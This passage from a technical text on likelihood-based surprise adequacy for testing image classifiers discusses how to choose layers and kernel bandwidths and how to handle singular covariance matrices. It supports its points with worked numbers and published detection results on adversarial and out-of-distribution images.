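A tester could avoid choosing a layer by joining the traces of all layers into one. Kim and colleagues found this infeasible for LSA because of the computation required and "precision loss". Neurons in later layers are functions of those in earlier ones, so many columns of the joined trace nearly repeat each other, which makes the covariance matrix hard to invert accurately.

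There may also be too few traces. By a 2023 count, the CIFAR-10 network has 7,796 neurons, but each class has only about 5,000 training images. For InceptionV3, a network with 76,267 neurons trained on ImageNet, the covariance matrix would have 5.8 billion entries and take about 47 gigabytes at eight bytes per entry. ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class, far too few to estimate it.

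Using every neuron wouldn't necessarily improve the likelihood score, even if it were possible. The distance-based score needs no covariance matrix, so Kim and colleagues could compute it on all neurons. On CIFAR-10 this gave 71.66% for BIM-B, whereas the last hidden layer alone gave 90.47%. The best single layer also scored higher than all neurons together for three of the other four attacks. On MNIST, all neurons and the last hidden layer gave results within half a point of each other on every attack, which suggests that this layer accounted for most of the distance.

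### Choosing a layer before seeing the failures

The tables identify the best layer only in hindsight, because comparing layers requires examples of the failures they should expose. A tester looking for failures that nobody has seen yet doesn't have those examples.

Abdelzad and colleagues choose the layer using a sample of out-of-distribution images. They build a detector at each layer from the training data alone and keep the layer whose detector makes the fewest errors on the sample. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, they tried four sets of out-of-distribution images and got the same layer each time. The chosen layer varied with the network and its training data, but it was always an early one.

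Anthony and Kamnitsas found that a grey square and a white ring on X-rays were easiest to detect at different depths, and that the layer weights that worked best for one made detection of the other worse. The best depth also varied for real differences. Pacemakers were easiest to detect after the network's 51st operation, while scans of women, in a network trained only on scans of men, were easiest to detect after the 44th. A stand-in is therefore only useful if it resembles the failures the tester is worried about. Abdelzad and colleagues' results suggest that almost any stand-in will do, possibly because their four datasets all contained entirely different pictures from the training set, whereas a square or a ring changes a small part of an otherwise familiar image.

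Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give rough guidance on which layers suit which kinds of novel input. They computed an energy score, a smoothed maximum of the activations with its sign reversed, at every layer of several networks. The early layers of a CIFAR-10 network were good candidates for detecting image corruptions such as noise and blur, while the best layers for detecting new kinds of object tended to be later. For images with added Gaussian noise, the ROC-AUC was 84.39% at the output and 99.65% at the best hidden layer.

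These gains overstate what a tester could expect, because the tester would have to guess both which layer to use and whether unfamiliar images score higher or lower there. Some layers gave unfamiliar images lower energy instead of higher, and Guglielmo and Masana reported whichever direction worked. They found no reliable rule for choosing a layer and conclude that the problem remains open. They also retrained networks so that hidden layers would separate familiar from unfamiliar images, which improved detection but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.33% to 78.2%. Retraining doesn't help someone testing an existing network, because it produces a different network.

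### Combining the scores of several layers

A tester who can't choose one layer can score each input at several. Adding the scores directly gives wide layers too much weight. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a training trace from the mean averages about the width of the layer, because each whitened direction contributes about one. A layer with 512 channels therefore produces squared distances about eight times as large as one with 64. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, describes a correction that divides each layer's score by the number of channels in that layer.

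Anthony and Kamnitsas instead standardise the score at each layer by subtracting the mean of the training scores and dividing by their standard deviation. LSA needs held-out data for this step, because a KDE contains a kernel centred on every training trace. The part of the score that depends on distance was 81.9 nats for the ordinary seven in the earlier example, but it would be zero or less for a training image, which is at distance zero from itself. Standardising with training scores would therefore make every new image look extremely surprising.

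On the X-rays, combining layers worked better than using the last hidden layer alone, but not as well as using the best single layer. For pacemakers, the ROC-AUC was 57.1% at the last hidden layer, 64.5% for the sum over all layers, 71.4% for the sum without the last hidden layer, and 75.1% for the best single layer, chosen in hindsight. Anthony and Kamnitsas also split the network into four sections, built a detector for each, and flagged an image if any of the four did. On pacemakers and scans of women together, this gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the rates for normal and unusual scans) of 71.4%, against 68.1% for an optimised weighted sum. They tuned the four thresholds on those same tasks, so 71.4% is closer to an upper limit than to a realistic estimate.

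*Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion* (2024) converts each layer's scores to p-values, which puts the layers on a common scale. Suppose a tester has LSA scores for 1,000 held-out normal inputs at each layer. If only about ten of them score at least as high as a new input at one layer, the new input's p-value there is about 0.01. The same calculation works at any layer, whatever its width or the scale of its scores.

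The method of combining the p-values matters when an input is unusual at only one layer. Suppose the p-values at three layers are 0.01, 0.5 and 0.5. Fisher's method adds up their logarithms and gives a combined p-value of about 0.06, because the two high p-values weaken the evidence from the first. The Cauchy combination test gives very small p-values more weight, and its result is 0.03. Fisher's method also assumes that the tests are independent, but tests on layers of the same network are not. Neither method can fully rank the most unusual inputs. With 1,000 held-out inputs, no p-value can be much below 0.001, so all inputs that exceed every held-out score at a layer get the same p-value there.

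*A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (2021) applies the same idea within a layer, computing a p-value for each channel. Taking the smallest p-value would favour wide layers. If the channels were independent, at least one p-value would fall below 0.01 by chance for 47% of normal inputs with 64 channels, and for 99% with 512. The framework instead uses the Simes test, which adjusts for the number of channels. This doesn't require a covariance matrix, but scoring channels separately can't detect unusual combinations of ordinary values, as LSA can.

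### Layer choice in transformers

Most recent image networks are transformers, which split a picture into patches and pass a vector for each patch through a series of similar blocks. In a standard vision transformer, these vectors have the same width in every block, so differences in width no longer affect comparisons between depths. Results from 2025 and 2026 still differ on which layer is best.

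In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) compared layers in seven image networks, mostly transformers, and found that the final layer was usually the best single choice. They scored an image by how confidently the network matched it to one of the known classes, and they applied components trained for the final layer to the outputs of earlier layers. This puts the earlier layers at a disadvantage that a KDE would avoid, because it is fitted to each layer separately.

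They also propose a way to choose a combination of layers without any unfamiliar images. For each candidate combination, which always includes the final layer, they average the layers' scores for each familiar image and make a histogram of these averages. They then pick the combination whose histogram has the lowest entropy, meaning the most concentrated scores. With one version of CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, this reduced the share of unfamiliar images that passed as familiar from 42.27% to 30.70%, at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones. These figures are averages over four test sets, and on one of them the share rose from 37.41% to 45.58%.

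The rule would need changes to work with LSA. It was used with scores between 0 and 1, whereas the spread of LSA varies greatly between layers, so the entropy would depend on how the tester set the histogram's bins. Concentrated scores also aren't always informative, because a layer that gave every image the same score would have the lowest possible entropy and detect nothing.

Other transformer results favour layers before the last. Guglielmo and Masana found that the best hidden layer of a vision transformer beat the output in four of eight comparisons, including both on ImageNet. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) is closer to LSA because it compares likelihoods. Its best results came from layers 16 and 21 of DINOv2, a 24-layer transformer, while layers 1, 6, 12 and the last layer did worse. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot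 OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) reports that the depth at which unfamiliar medical images stand out depends on the type of scan.

None of these transformer studies used a KDE, so they only suggest which layers to try first for LSA. A layer about two-thirds of the way through the network is a more sensible starting point than the last one. A tester would still have to compare a few depths on stand-in failures, because a KDE may fit the activations badly even at a layer where a confidence score or a likelihood ratio works well.

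## How wide the kernel should be

After choosing a layer, a tester has to choose the kernel's width. According to SciPy's documentation, the width affects a density estimate much more than the kernel's shape does. Kim and colleagues used Scott's rule, which is SciPy's default.

### Spiky and blurred estimates

The three training activations from the first example, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, show what goes wrong when the kernel is much too narrow or much too wide. The table gives the LSA of three new activations. The first lies between two training values, the second just outside their range, and the third far outside it.

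| Kernel width | New activation 1.1 | New activation 1.45 | New activation 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 9.9 | 1.2 | 448 |
| 0.2 | −0.33 | 0.00 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 1.617 | 1.623 | 1.695 |

With the narrowest kernel, 1.1 looks much more surprising than 1.45, even though 1.1 is in the middle of the training data. This is because 1.1 is five kernel widths from the nearest training value, while 1.45 is only two and a half away. A kernel ten times as wide fills the gap between the training values and makes 1.45 look more surprising than 1.1. The widest kernel keeps that order but nearly erases the differences, so the estimated density at 2.0 is only 8% lower than at 1.1.

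Chacón and Duong (2018), in *Multivariate Kernel Smoothing and Its Applications*, describe the choice of kernel width as a trade-off between variance and bias. A narrow kernel fits the data so closely that another sample would give a very different estimate. A wide kernel gives much the same estimate for every sample, but differs systematically from the true density.

### Where the rules of thumb come from

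Both errors can be written as functions of the bandwidth factor h. For a small h, the bias grows in proportion to h², so its square grows as h⁴. The variance is proportional to 1/(nhᵈ), because the number of traces within a kernel's reach is roughly proportional to nhᵈ. The average squared error, added up over the whole space, is therefore about

A × h⁴ + B / (n × hᵈ)

where A and B don't depend on h or n. Setting the derivative to zero gives h^(d+4) = dB/(4An), so the best h is proportional to n^(−1/(d+4)). This is where the exponent in Scott's rule comes from.

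The difficulty is that A depends on how sharply the true density curves, which nobody knows. Sheather (2004) gives the formula for a single variable, in which a rougher density calls for a narrower kernel. The rules of thumb avoid the problem by assuming that the data are Gaussian. Chacón and Duong give the factor that minimises the approximate error in that case:

h = (4/(d+2))^(1/(d+4)) × n^(−1/(d+4))

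SciPy offers this as Silverman's rule. Scott's rule drops the first term, which always lies between 0.92 and 1.06, so the two rules give similar widths. The table shows both for 5,000 traces.

| Width of the trace (d) | Scott's factor | Silverman's factor | Squared error with Scott's factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 36% |
| 64 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 161% |
| 128 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 177% |
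| 512 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 194% |

As the number of values in a trace grows, the kernel becomes almost as wide as the data, and more training inputs hardly narrow it. Scott's factor, h, falls to 0.5 with about 16,000 traces of 10 values, but with 128 values this would take about 5 × 10³⁹ traces. Chacón and Duong point out that a KDE is the density one would get by adding random noise, shaped like the kernel, to the training points. The noise has h² times the variance of the data, so at h = 0.94 the estimate has 1.88 times the variance of the data in every direction and is 37% wider.

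The last column uses their exact error formula for Gaussian data to give the squared error as a percentage of the error from estimating zero density everywhere. Scott's rule does very well with one neuron but worse than the zero estimate with 128, where Silverman's rule is far worse still, at about 2,360%. No width does noticeably better than the zero estimate at 128 neurons. The formula for the best h assumes that the kernel is much narrower than the data, but at 128 neurons it gives a kernel nearly as wide as the data, so the approximation no longer holds.

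Biroli and Mézard (2024), in *Kernel Density Estimators in Large Dimensions*, also reject squared error for high-dimensional data. They let the number of dimensions and the number of points grow together, and find that below a certain bandwidth the average squared error reflects unusual samples instead of typical ones. In an unusual sample, a training point happens to fall very close to the point being scored, where the training point's kernel is extremely tall.

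Squared error is also a poor match for LSA in narrow layers, where the rules work as intended. Suppose the true density is 0.40 at a common activation and 10⁻⁶ at a rare one, and the estimates are 0.38 and 10⁻⁹. The squared errors are 0.0004 and about 10⁻¹², so correcting the second estimate would barely reduce the total. In LSA, however, the first error is 0.05 nats and the second is 6.9. Minimising squared error mainly improves the estimate in dense regions, whereas a tester mostly wants to rank inputs in sparse ones.

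### What the width does to the ranking

Within one class, only the last term of the score differs between inputs:

−log(the sum over i of exp(−rᵢ²/(2h²)))

As before, rᵢ is the whitened distance to training trace i. Making h very small or very large reduces this to a simpler score.

Let r be the distance from the input's trace to the nearest training trace, and n the number of training traces. The sum is at least its largest term, exp(−r²/(2h²)), and at most n times that term. The score therefore lies between r²/(2h²) − log n and r²/(2h²). As h shrinks, r²/(2h²) grows without limit while log n stays the same, so for small h, LSA ranks inputs by distance to the nearest training trace.

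At ordinary widths, these bounds also guarantee that one input scores higher than another if its squared distance to the nearest trace is larger by more than 2h² × log n. For 5,000 traces and h = 0.94, this threshold is about 15. If the nearest trace is 12 away for one input and 12.7 away for another, the second must score higher, wherever the other 4,999 traces are. Biroli and Mézard show that, below a critical bandwidth, the nearest point determines the logarithm of the density to leading order. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) similarly replaces the sum with its largest term.

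For a large h, every exponent is close to zero, and exp(−r²/(2h²)) is approximately 1 − r²/(2h²). The score then depends on the average of rᵢ² over all the training traces. This average has two parts: the squared distance from the new trace to the mean of the group, and the average squared distance of the training traces from that same mean. In whitened coordinates the second part is about d, whatever the new input. Leaving out terms that are the same for every input,

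LSA ≈ M² / (2h²)

where M is the Mahalanobis distance. A very wide kernel therefore ranks inputs by how far they are from the mean, and the positions of individual training traces no longer matter.

Moriyama (2026) proves in *On large bandwidth matrix values kernel smoothed estimators for multi-index models* that the estimate becomes flat in this limit. Once rescaled for the size of the kernel, it approaches the kernel's central height at every point. The differences between inputs become a small correction, so a tester who wants this ranking should calculate the Mahalanobis distance directly.

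At the default width, a 128-neuron layer is usually closer to the narrow-kernel limit than to the wide-kernel limit. The width is measured along a single direction, but the distance between two traces combines their differences in all 128. Two training traces are typically about 16 apart in whitened coordinates, or 17 kernel widths.

The two rankings often agree, because an input far from every training trace is usually far from their mean too. They disagree when a class has no traces near its mean. Suppose half of a class's training traces have a value of −1 on some neuron and the other half have +1, perhaps because only some people write a seven with a crossbar. A new input with a value of 0 is at the mean but 1 away from every training input. An input with a value of 1.2 is farther from the mean but only 0.2 from half of the training inputs. On this neuron alone, 0 is the more surprising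 value only if the kernel is narrower than about 0.86. Scott's factor is below that width for 10 neurons and above it for 64.

The width also affects comparisons between classes. Each class's constant, ½ log(det S), doesn't change with h, but the distance part grows as h shrinks. Suppose one input is 12 away from its nearest trace, and a second input is 11 away from its nearest trace but belongs to a class whose constant is 20 nats higher. At h = 0.94 the nearest traces contribute 81.9 and 68.8 nats, so with the constant added, the second input scores about 7 nats higher. At half that width they contribute 328 and 275 nats, and the first input scores about 32 nats higher. A detection result that pools all the classes can therefore change with the width even if the ranking within every class stays the same.

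### Widths used in practice

Weiss and colleagues tested whether a better bandwidth would make LSA's results vary less across their 100 retrained MNIST networks. They measured how well LSA separated FGSM images from normal test images in every network at several bandwidths. The bandwidth affected both the typical ROC-AUC and its spread. Scott's and Silverman's rules gave good detection with little spread.

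This is a reason to keep the default, but it doesn't justify the theory behind it. A bandwidth that gives a poor density estimate can still rank attacked images above normal ones, particularly if the attacked images are farther from every training trace. The experiment also used only one architecture, one easy dataset and one attack. We can't tell from it how the rules perform on ordinary misclassified images, which may be much closer to the training data.

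Feinman and colleagues tuned a separate width for each dataset. Their paper doesn't list the values, but the code they released, *detecting adversarial samples*, does:

| Dataset | Kernel width |
|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.26 |
| SVHN | 1.00 |

According to a comment in the code, these values came from cross-validation. The code uses scikit-learn's round kernel, so they are widths in raw activation units and aren't comparable with Scott's factors. The CIFAR-10 kernel is less than a quarter as wide as the MNIST one, but it may smooth the data just as much if the CIFAR-10 network's activations also vary less. The code includes a warning to tune the width again if the network changes. Copying the values into SciPy would also be a mistake, because SciPy treats a numeric bandwidth as a factor, so 1.20 would mean 1.2 times the standard deviation of the data in every direction.

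### Choosing a width from the training data

A more principled method is to choose the width that gives the highest likelihood to data the estimate hasn't seen. If we scored the training traces themselves, the best width would be zero, because each trace is at the centre of its own kernel. Cross-validation avoids this by fitting the KDE to some of the traces and scoring the rest.

This criterion suits LSA better than squared error because it uses the logarithm of the density, as LSA does. In effect, it chooses the width that gives ordinary held-out inputs the lowest average LSA. It also estimates which width minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Biroli and Mézard recommend for high-dimensional data as a measure of how much two distributions differ.

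In a wide layer, the best kernel width h can be approximated by assuming that the nearest trace supplies nearly all of the density. The log density of a held-out trace is then −d log h − r²/(2h²) plus a constant, where d is the number of neurons and r is the distance to the nearest trace. This is highest when h² = r²/d. For many held-out traces, the best h² is the average r² divided by d. With 128 neurons and nearest traces 12 away, this gives h = 1.06, a little wider than Scott's 0.94. If 1% of the traces are outliers with nearest traces 40 away, h rises to 1.11, so a few mislabelled or damaged training images can widen the kernel for the whole class.

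The search takes little computation once the whitened distances are available, because they don't depend on h and the tester can reuse them for every candidate width. However, cross-validation uses only familiar data, so the width that best describes ordinary sevens may not be the one that best separates them from strange ones.

Statisticians have also developed more refined ways to minimise squared error. The rules of thumb assume a Gaussian to get the density's curvature. A plug-in rule instead estimates the curvature from a rough density estimate made with a pilot bandwidth, then uses it to calculate the final bandwidth. Unbiased cross-validation estimates the squared error directly by leaving out one point at a time, and smoothed cross-validation makes this more stable with a pilot estimate.

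Chacón and Duong compared these methods on 500 samples of 1,000 points from a two-dimensional density with three peaks. The median result from the Gaussian rule of thumb blurred away the smallest peak. Unbiased cross-validation got the kernel's size about right on average, but its results varied a lot between samples and sometimes tilted the kernel in completely the wrong direction. The plug-in rule and smoothed cross-validation stayed close to the best possible kernel, with a slight tendency to blur. Chacón and Duong recommend these two methods.

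Their advice is hard to apply to a layer with 128 neurons. In d dimensions, the plug-in rule for a full bandwidth matrix uses d⁴ fourth derivatives, which is 16 in two dimensions and 268 million in 128. The rule's relative error shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(d+6)), where n is the number of traces. At 128 neurons, increasing n from 1 to 5,000 would reduce this factor by only 12%. A tester could avoid most of the computation by keeping the covariance matrix for the kernel's shape and choosing only the factor h, but the method would still minimise squared error.

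### Different widths in different places

The kernel width can also vary. Chacón and Duong distinguish balloon estimators, whose width depends on the point being scored, from sample point estimators, which give each training point its own width. The kernels are usually narrow where data are plentiful and wide where data are sparse, which could preserve detail in the middle of a class without leaving spikes at its edges.

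In a wide layer, moderate changes in kernel width have large effects. Doubling the width of one kernel in 128 dimensions lowers its peak log density by 128 × log 2, or 89 nats, because the kernel spreads over much more space. But the wider kernel also falls off more slowly. If the width factor is 0.94 before doubling, the doubled kernel is higher than the original at distances beyond about 14.

The strange seven from the earlier example had its nearest trace 40 away and scored about 733. If that trace were isolated and received a kernel twice as wide, the score would fall to about 139. The image would still look more surprising than the ordinary seven, which scored −95, but one outlier in the training set would have removed most of the gap. Other strange images might have no such outlier nearby, so the ranking of strange images would depend heavily on which odd images the training set contained.

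### Tuning on known failures

A tester who already has some misclassified or attacked images could try several widths and keep the one that detects them best. This targets detection more directly than choosing the width by likelihood or squared error. But the detection rate on those same images is too optimistic, because the tester chose the width that maximized it.

Part of the gain is luck. If ten widths are equally good and each measured ROC-AUC has independent random error with a standard deviation of one point, the highest-scoring width will look about 1.5 points better than it is. Measuring the chosen width on fresh images removes this bias.

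Like the choice of layer, though, the width may suit only the kind of failure it was tuned on. A width tuned on FGSM images may work because those images are far from all the training data, and so may do little to help detect a photograph of a familiar object that falls in a gap between two clusters. To estimate how well the score will find unforeseen failures, the tester has to tune it on some kinds of failure and test it on others.

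## When the covariance matrix cannot be inverted

Every bandwidth rule multiplies the covariance matrix S of the training traces by some factor, so none of them helps if S cannot be inverted. The kernel formula uses the inverse of S to measure whitened distances and the determinant of S to set the kernel's height.

Whitening and the kernel both fail if the training traces don't vary at all in some direction. Whitening divides by the standard deviation in each direction, and in that direction it is zero. The kernel becomes infinitely thin there, so it would have to be infinitely tall to keep a total volume of one. The covariance matrix is then singular, meaning that its determinant is zero and it has no inverse.

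### How directions go missing

The simplest cause is a neuron whose activation is constant within a class, like the earlier one that responds only to sevens. Its row and column in the covariance matrix for the class of ones contain only zeros.

The covariance matrix also cannot be inverted when one neuron is a linear combination of others, even if every neuron varies a lot. For example, if two neurons are exact copies with variance 1, all four entries of their covariance matrix are 1, and the determinant is 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0. The same problem occurs in a layer that expands 64 values into 128 without an activation function. All 128 outputs are weighted sums of the same 64 values, apart from constants, so at least 64 directions have no variance.

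S is singular when a group has too few traces, even if no neuron is redundant. Two points always lie on a line and three on a plane. In general, n traces vary in at most n − 1 directions around their mean, so a group needs at least one more trace than it has neurons.

These causes have different consequences for new inputs. A neuron that is a sum of others because of the network's design will be the same sum for every new input, so dropping it loses no information. A neuron that was silent for all the training images of a one might respond to a strange image that the network classifies as a one, which is the kind of surprise a tester wants to find. If a direction is missing only because there were too few traces, ordinary new inputs will vary in it.

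### Fifty traces for 64 neurons

Kim and colleagues ran into the shortage of traces when they fitted the scores to random samples of the training set to save time. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, to compare each resulting ranking of the test inputs with the ranking from the full training set. The table shows their results for 10% samples, averaged over 20 repetitions, and the average number of traces this leaves per class.

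| Dataset | Traces per class in a 10% sample | Neurons in the layer | Rank correlation, LSA | Rank correlation, Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 500 | 120 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| SVHN | 733 | 128 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 127 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 64 | nan | 0.64 |
| ImageNet | 128 | not reported | failed | 0.75 |

CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images in 100 classes, or 500 per class. A 10% sample leaves about 50 traces per class for 64 neurons. Fifty traces vary in at most 49 directions, so at least 15 of the 64 directions have no variance and the covariance matrix cannot be inverted. The result for LSA is "nan" ("not a number"). With a 30% sample, there are about 150 traces per class, and the rank correlation is 0.95. The traces are grouped by the network's predicted class, so group sizes vary around these averages, and one undefined score may be enough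 to make the whole average "nan".

The same count probably explains the failure on ImageNet, which has about 1,281 training images per class. A 10% sample has about 128 images per class. Kim and colleagues used the last activation layer they list for InceptionV3. They don't give its width, but in the standard design every layer in that network's final block has at least 192 channels. The matrix must be singular unless the variance threshold removed at least a third of the neurons. With a 30% sample, or about 384 traces per class, LSA worked, with a rank correlation of 0.92.

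Results for the Mahalanobis distance support this explanation. This distance also needs the inverse of the covariance matrix, although the software evidently returned a number even for the small samples. Its rankings hardly changed on the three datasets with several times more traces than neurons, but they changed a lot on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

Kim and colleagues also report in a footnote that LSA is impossible on ImageNet with the default variance threshold of 10⁻⁵. Neurons that are silent for a whole class are a more likely cause of this failure than a shortage of traces, since a full class has far more images than any layer in the final block has channels. With 1,000 classes, a neuron can be silent for many of them and still vary enough over the whole training set to pass the threshold.

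With slightly more traces than neurons, the covariance matrix can be inverted but is still inaccurate. Suppose 64 uncorrelated neurons each have a true variance of 1. Random matrix theory predicts that the estimated variances along the rotated axes will range from about 0.12 to 2.7 with 150 traces, and from about 0.41 to 1.8 even with 500. Whitening then magnifies some directions and shrinks others only because of which images were in the sample.

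### Rounding error

Because computers round, SciPy's function may not detect that S is singular. It factors S with the Cholesky method, which goes through the neurons in order and takes the square root of the variance that the earlier neurons leave unexplained. If a neuron is an exact copy of an earlier one, this variance should be zero, but after rounding it might be 10⁻¹⁷ or −10⁻¹⁷. The program stops with an error if the value is negative, because it has no real square root. If the value is positive, the program continues with a kernel of almost no thickness, and the scores then depend on rounding error.

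Older versions of SciPy could fail without an error message. In one such version, Kern's function inverts S directly and takes the square root of the determinant. If rounding makes the determinant negative, the square root is undefined, and so is every score in the group. With 15 missing directions, as in the CIFAR-100 sample, the sign of the computed determinant is roughly random, so some determinants will almost certainly be negative over 100 classes and 20 repetitions. We can't tell which version Kim and colleagues used, but an older one would explain why they got "nan" instead of an error.

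The old calculation could also fail on an invertible matrix. The determinant is a product of 128 factors, one per direction, and if they are small, the product can be too small for the computer to represent. With 5,000 traces and Scott's rule, the determinant rounds to zero when the variances along the rotated axes have a geometric mean below about 5 × 10⁻⁴. The density then becomes infinite or undefined. An infinite density gives an LSA of minus infinity, so the input ranks as the least surprising of all.

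The current version of Kern's function avoids this problem by summing the logarithms of the Cholesky factor's diagonal entries. It also stops with an explanation when the factorisation fails.

### Nearly singular matrices

A few directions can dominate the score when the matrix is almost singular, even though inverting it causes no error. Suppose two uncorrelated neurons have variances of 1 and 10⁻⁶. A difference of 3 between a new trace and a training trace in the first neuron adds 3²/2, or 4.5 nats, to the exponent, while a difference of only 0.01 in the second adds 0.01²/(2 × 10⁻⁶), or 50 nats. Dividing by the squared bandwidth factor scales both numbers equally, to about 5.1 and 57 in a layer of 128 neurons with 5,000 traces.

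This is correct if the second neuron's low variance is meaningful, because a shift of 0.01 is ten standard deviations. But the network may hardly respond to the shift. If the next layer multiplies both neurons by similar weights, a change of 3 in the first affects the output 300 times as much as a change of 0.01 in the second. LSA measures only how rare an activation is, so a slight difference in image compression could raise the score more than a large change in a neuron that matters to the output.

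The determinant also shifts each class's baseline score. The second neuron adds ½ log(10⁻⁶), or −6.9 nats, to every score in its class. Twenty such neurons lower the baseline by 138 nats compared with a class in which the same neurons have a variance of 1.

### Dropping neurons

The original fix is the variance threshold described earlier. In their instructions for the code, Kim and colleagues advise raising it above 10⁻⁵ if the program reports "NaN, infinity or a value too large". The threshold removes constant neurons, but it keeps two identical neurons if their variance is high, and the matrix still can't be inverted. It also removes neurons that were nearly inactive in training, so the score doesn't register when a strange input activates them.

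The right threshold depends on the scale of the activations, which is partly arbitrary. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged. The neuron's variance becomes 100 times larger, so the neuron may pass a threshold it failed before.

In 2023, Kim and colleagues tested five thresholds, and no threshold, on one layer in each of four networks. The number of neurons that remained shows how much the scale varies.

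| Variance threshold | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 0 | 0 | 42 | 30 |
| 10⁻² | 4 | 0 | 127 | 64 |
| 10⁻³ | 70 | 71 | 128 | 64 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 111 | 126 | 128 | 64 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 120 | 127 | 128 | 64 |
| None | 128 | 128 | 128 | 64 |

A threshold of 10⁻¹ removed every neuron on MNIST and CIFAR-10, leaving no activations to score. On SVHN and CIFAR-100, thresholds of 10⁻³ or lower removed no neurons. LSA also worked without a threshold on all four networks, so none needed one to make the covariance matrix invertible.

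The next table shows how well LSA separated attacked MNIST images from normal ones, measured by ROC-AUC.

| Variance threshold | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 83.78% | 57.15% | 73.41% | 76.54% |
| 10⁻³ | 91.57% | 80.49% | 90.59% | 95.97% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 90.13% | 78.48% | 86.21% | 95.78% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 90.15% | 78.30% | 85.93% | 95.77% |
| None | 89.86% | 78.89% | 85.43% | 95.74% |

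Removing 58 of the 128 neurons improved all four results, most clearly for BIM-B, but keeping only four neurons made them much worse. On CIFAR-10, a threshold of 10⁻³ raised the FGSM result from 60.65% to 70.58% and lowered the C&W result from 50.26% to 46.95%. The results for BIM-A, BIM-B and JSMA changed by less than a percentage point. A threshold of 10⁻³ was best in seven of the ten combinations of dataset and attack, including C&W on MNIST in the count, although the results there are erratic.

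This suggests that the low-variance neurons were mostly adding noise, as the two-neuron example would predict, but it doesn't justify using 10⁻³ everywhere. That threshold has no effect on SVHN, and on CIFAR-100 the only threshold that removed any neurons, 10⁻¹, lowered all the results by 0.1 to 2.9 points. Each network was also trained only once, and Kim and colleagues compared the thresholds on the same images they used to report the results.

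Weiss and Tonella provide an option to keep a fixed number of the highest-variance neurons, which lets the tester make sure that there are enough traces for the number of neurons kept. With 50 traces per class, for example, keeping 25 neurons leaves two traces per neuron. However, if the neuron with the highest variance has an exact copy, this rule keeps both and the matrix is still singular. The rule also discards low-variance neurons even when there are plenty of traces.

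### Adding a constant to the diagonal

Another repair keeps all the neurons and adds a small number ε to each diagonal entry of S. This raises the variance in every direction by ε, so no direction has zero variance. Weiss and Tonella's code sets ε automatically and keeps it small to distort the scores as little as possible.

The difficulty is that ε determines how much a change in a constant neuron raises the novelty score. The table shows the increase in nats for a shift of 0.01, before division by the squared bandwidth factor.

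| ε | Neuron with variance 10⁻⁶ | Constant neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 50 | 500,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 25 | 50 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three values are small next to a typical variance of 1 and make the matrix invertible. But depending on the value, the same shift in a constant neuron can outweigh everything else in the trace or hardly count at all. We can't tell from the training data which is right, because that neuron never changes in them.

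With too few traces, a tiny ε is worse, because it makes ordinary inputs look extremely unusual. Suppose the 64 neurons of the CIFAR-100 layer have a true variance of 0.01 in every direction, but the 50 traces of a class do not vary in 15 directions. A typical new image from the class differs from the traces in all 15. With the true variances, these differences would add 15 × 0.01/(2 × 0.01), or 7.5 nats, to the image's novelty score. With ε = 10⁻¹⁰, they would add 750 million nats. The ranking would then depend almost entirely on the directions missing from the sample.

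### Principal components

SciPy's documentation recommends principal component analysis for data that lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. This rotates the axes in the same way as the first step of whitening, then keeps only the directions with enough variance. It handles neurons that are copies or linear combinations of others, which a threshold on single neurons can't detect. It also works when there are too few traces to invert the full covariance matrix, as long as the tester keeps fewer directions than there are traces.

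Principal component analysis discards any change outside the directions it keeps. Suppose two neurons always had equal values in training. The analysis keeps their sum and drops their difference, which never varied. If a new input puts one neuron 3 above its mean and the other 3 below, their sum is still average, so the input gets a low novelty score even though the two neurons never differed in training.

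A tester can recover this information by also recording each trace's distance from the retained directions. A large distance is a warning if the dropped directions come from silent neurons, but it is mostly noise if they come from a small sample. The tester should also keep the same number of directions for every class, so that the densities are in the same units.

### Simpler covariance matrices

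A diagonal covariance matrix keeps the variance of each neuron and sets all the covariances to zero. It is singular only if a neuron is constant, so copied neurons and small samples no longer prevent inversion. However, the kernel does not account for correlations between neurons. In the earlier example of two neurons with a covariance of 0.8, the squared whitened distances were 1.11 for the difference (1, 1) and 10 for (1, −1). With a diagonal matrix, both are 2. The kernels are still centred on real traces, so the density estimate keeps some information about the correlation, but a kernel nearly as wide as the data blurs most of it.

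With a diagonal covariance matrix, redundant neurons also count several times. If a layer has ten copies of one neuron, a shift of three standard deviations adds 4.5 nats to the novelty score for each copy, or 45 in total. With the copies removed and a full covariance matrix, the same shift would add only 4.5.

Shrinkage is a compromise between S and its diagonal version D. It replaces S with (1 − α)S + αD, where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, the covariance of 0.8 becomes 0.72, and the two squared distances become 1.16 and 7.14, which keeps most of the contrast between them. Neurons that are exact copies of each other no longer make the matrix singular, but constant neurons still do, because their variance is also zero in D. Shrinking towards a matrix with the average variance in every diagonal entry fixes that too, but it treats all neurons as if their scales were more similar than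 they are.

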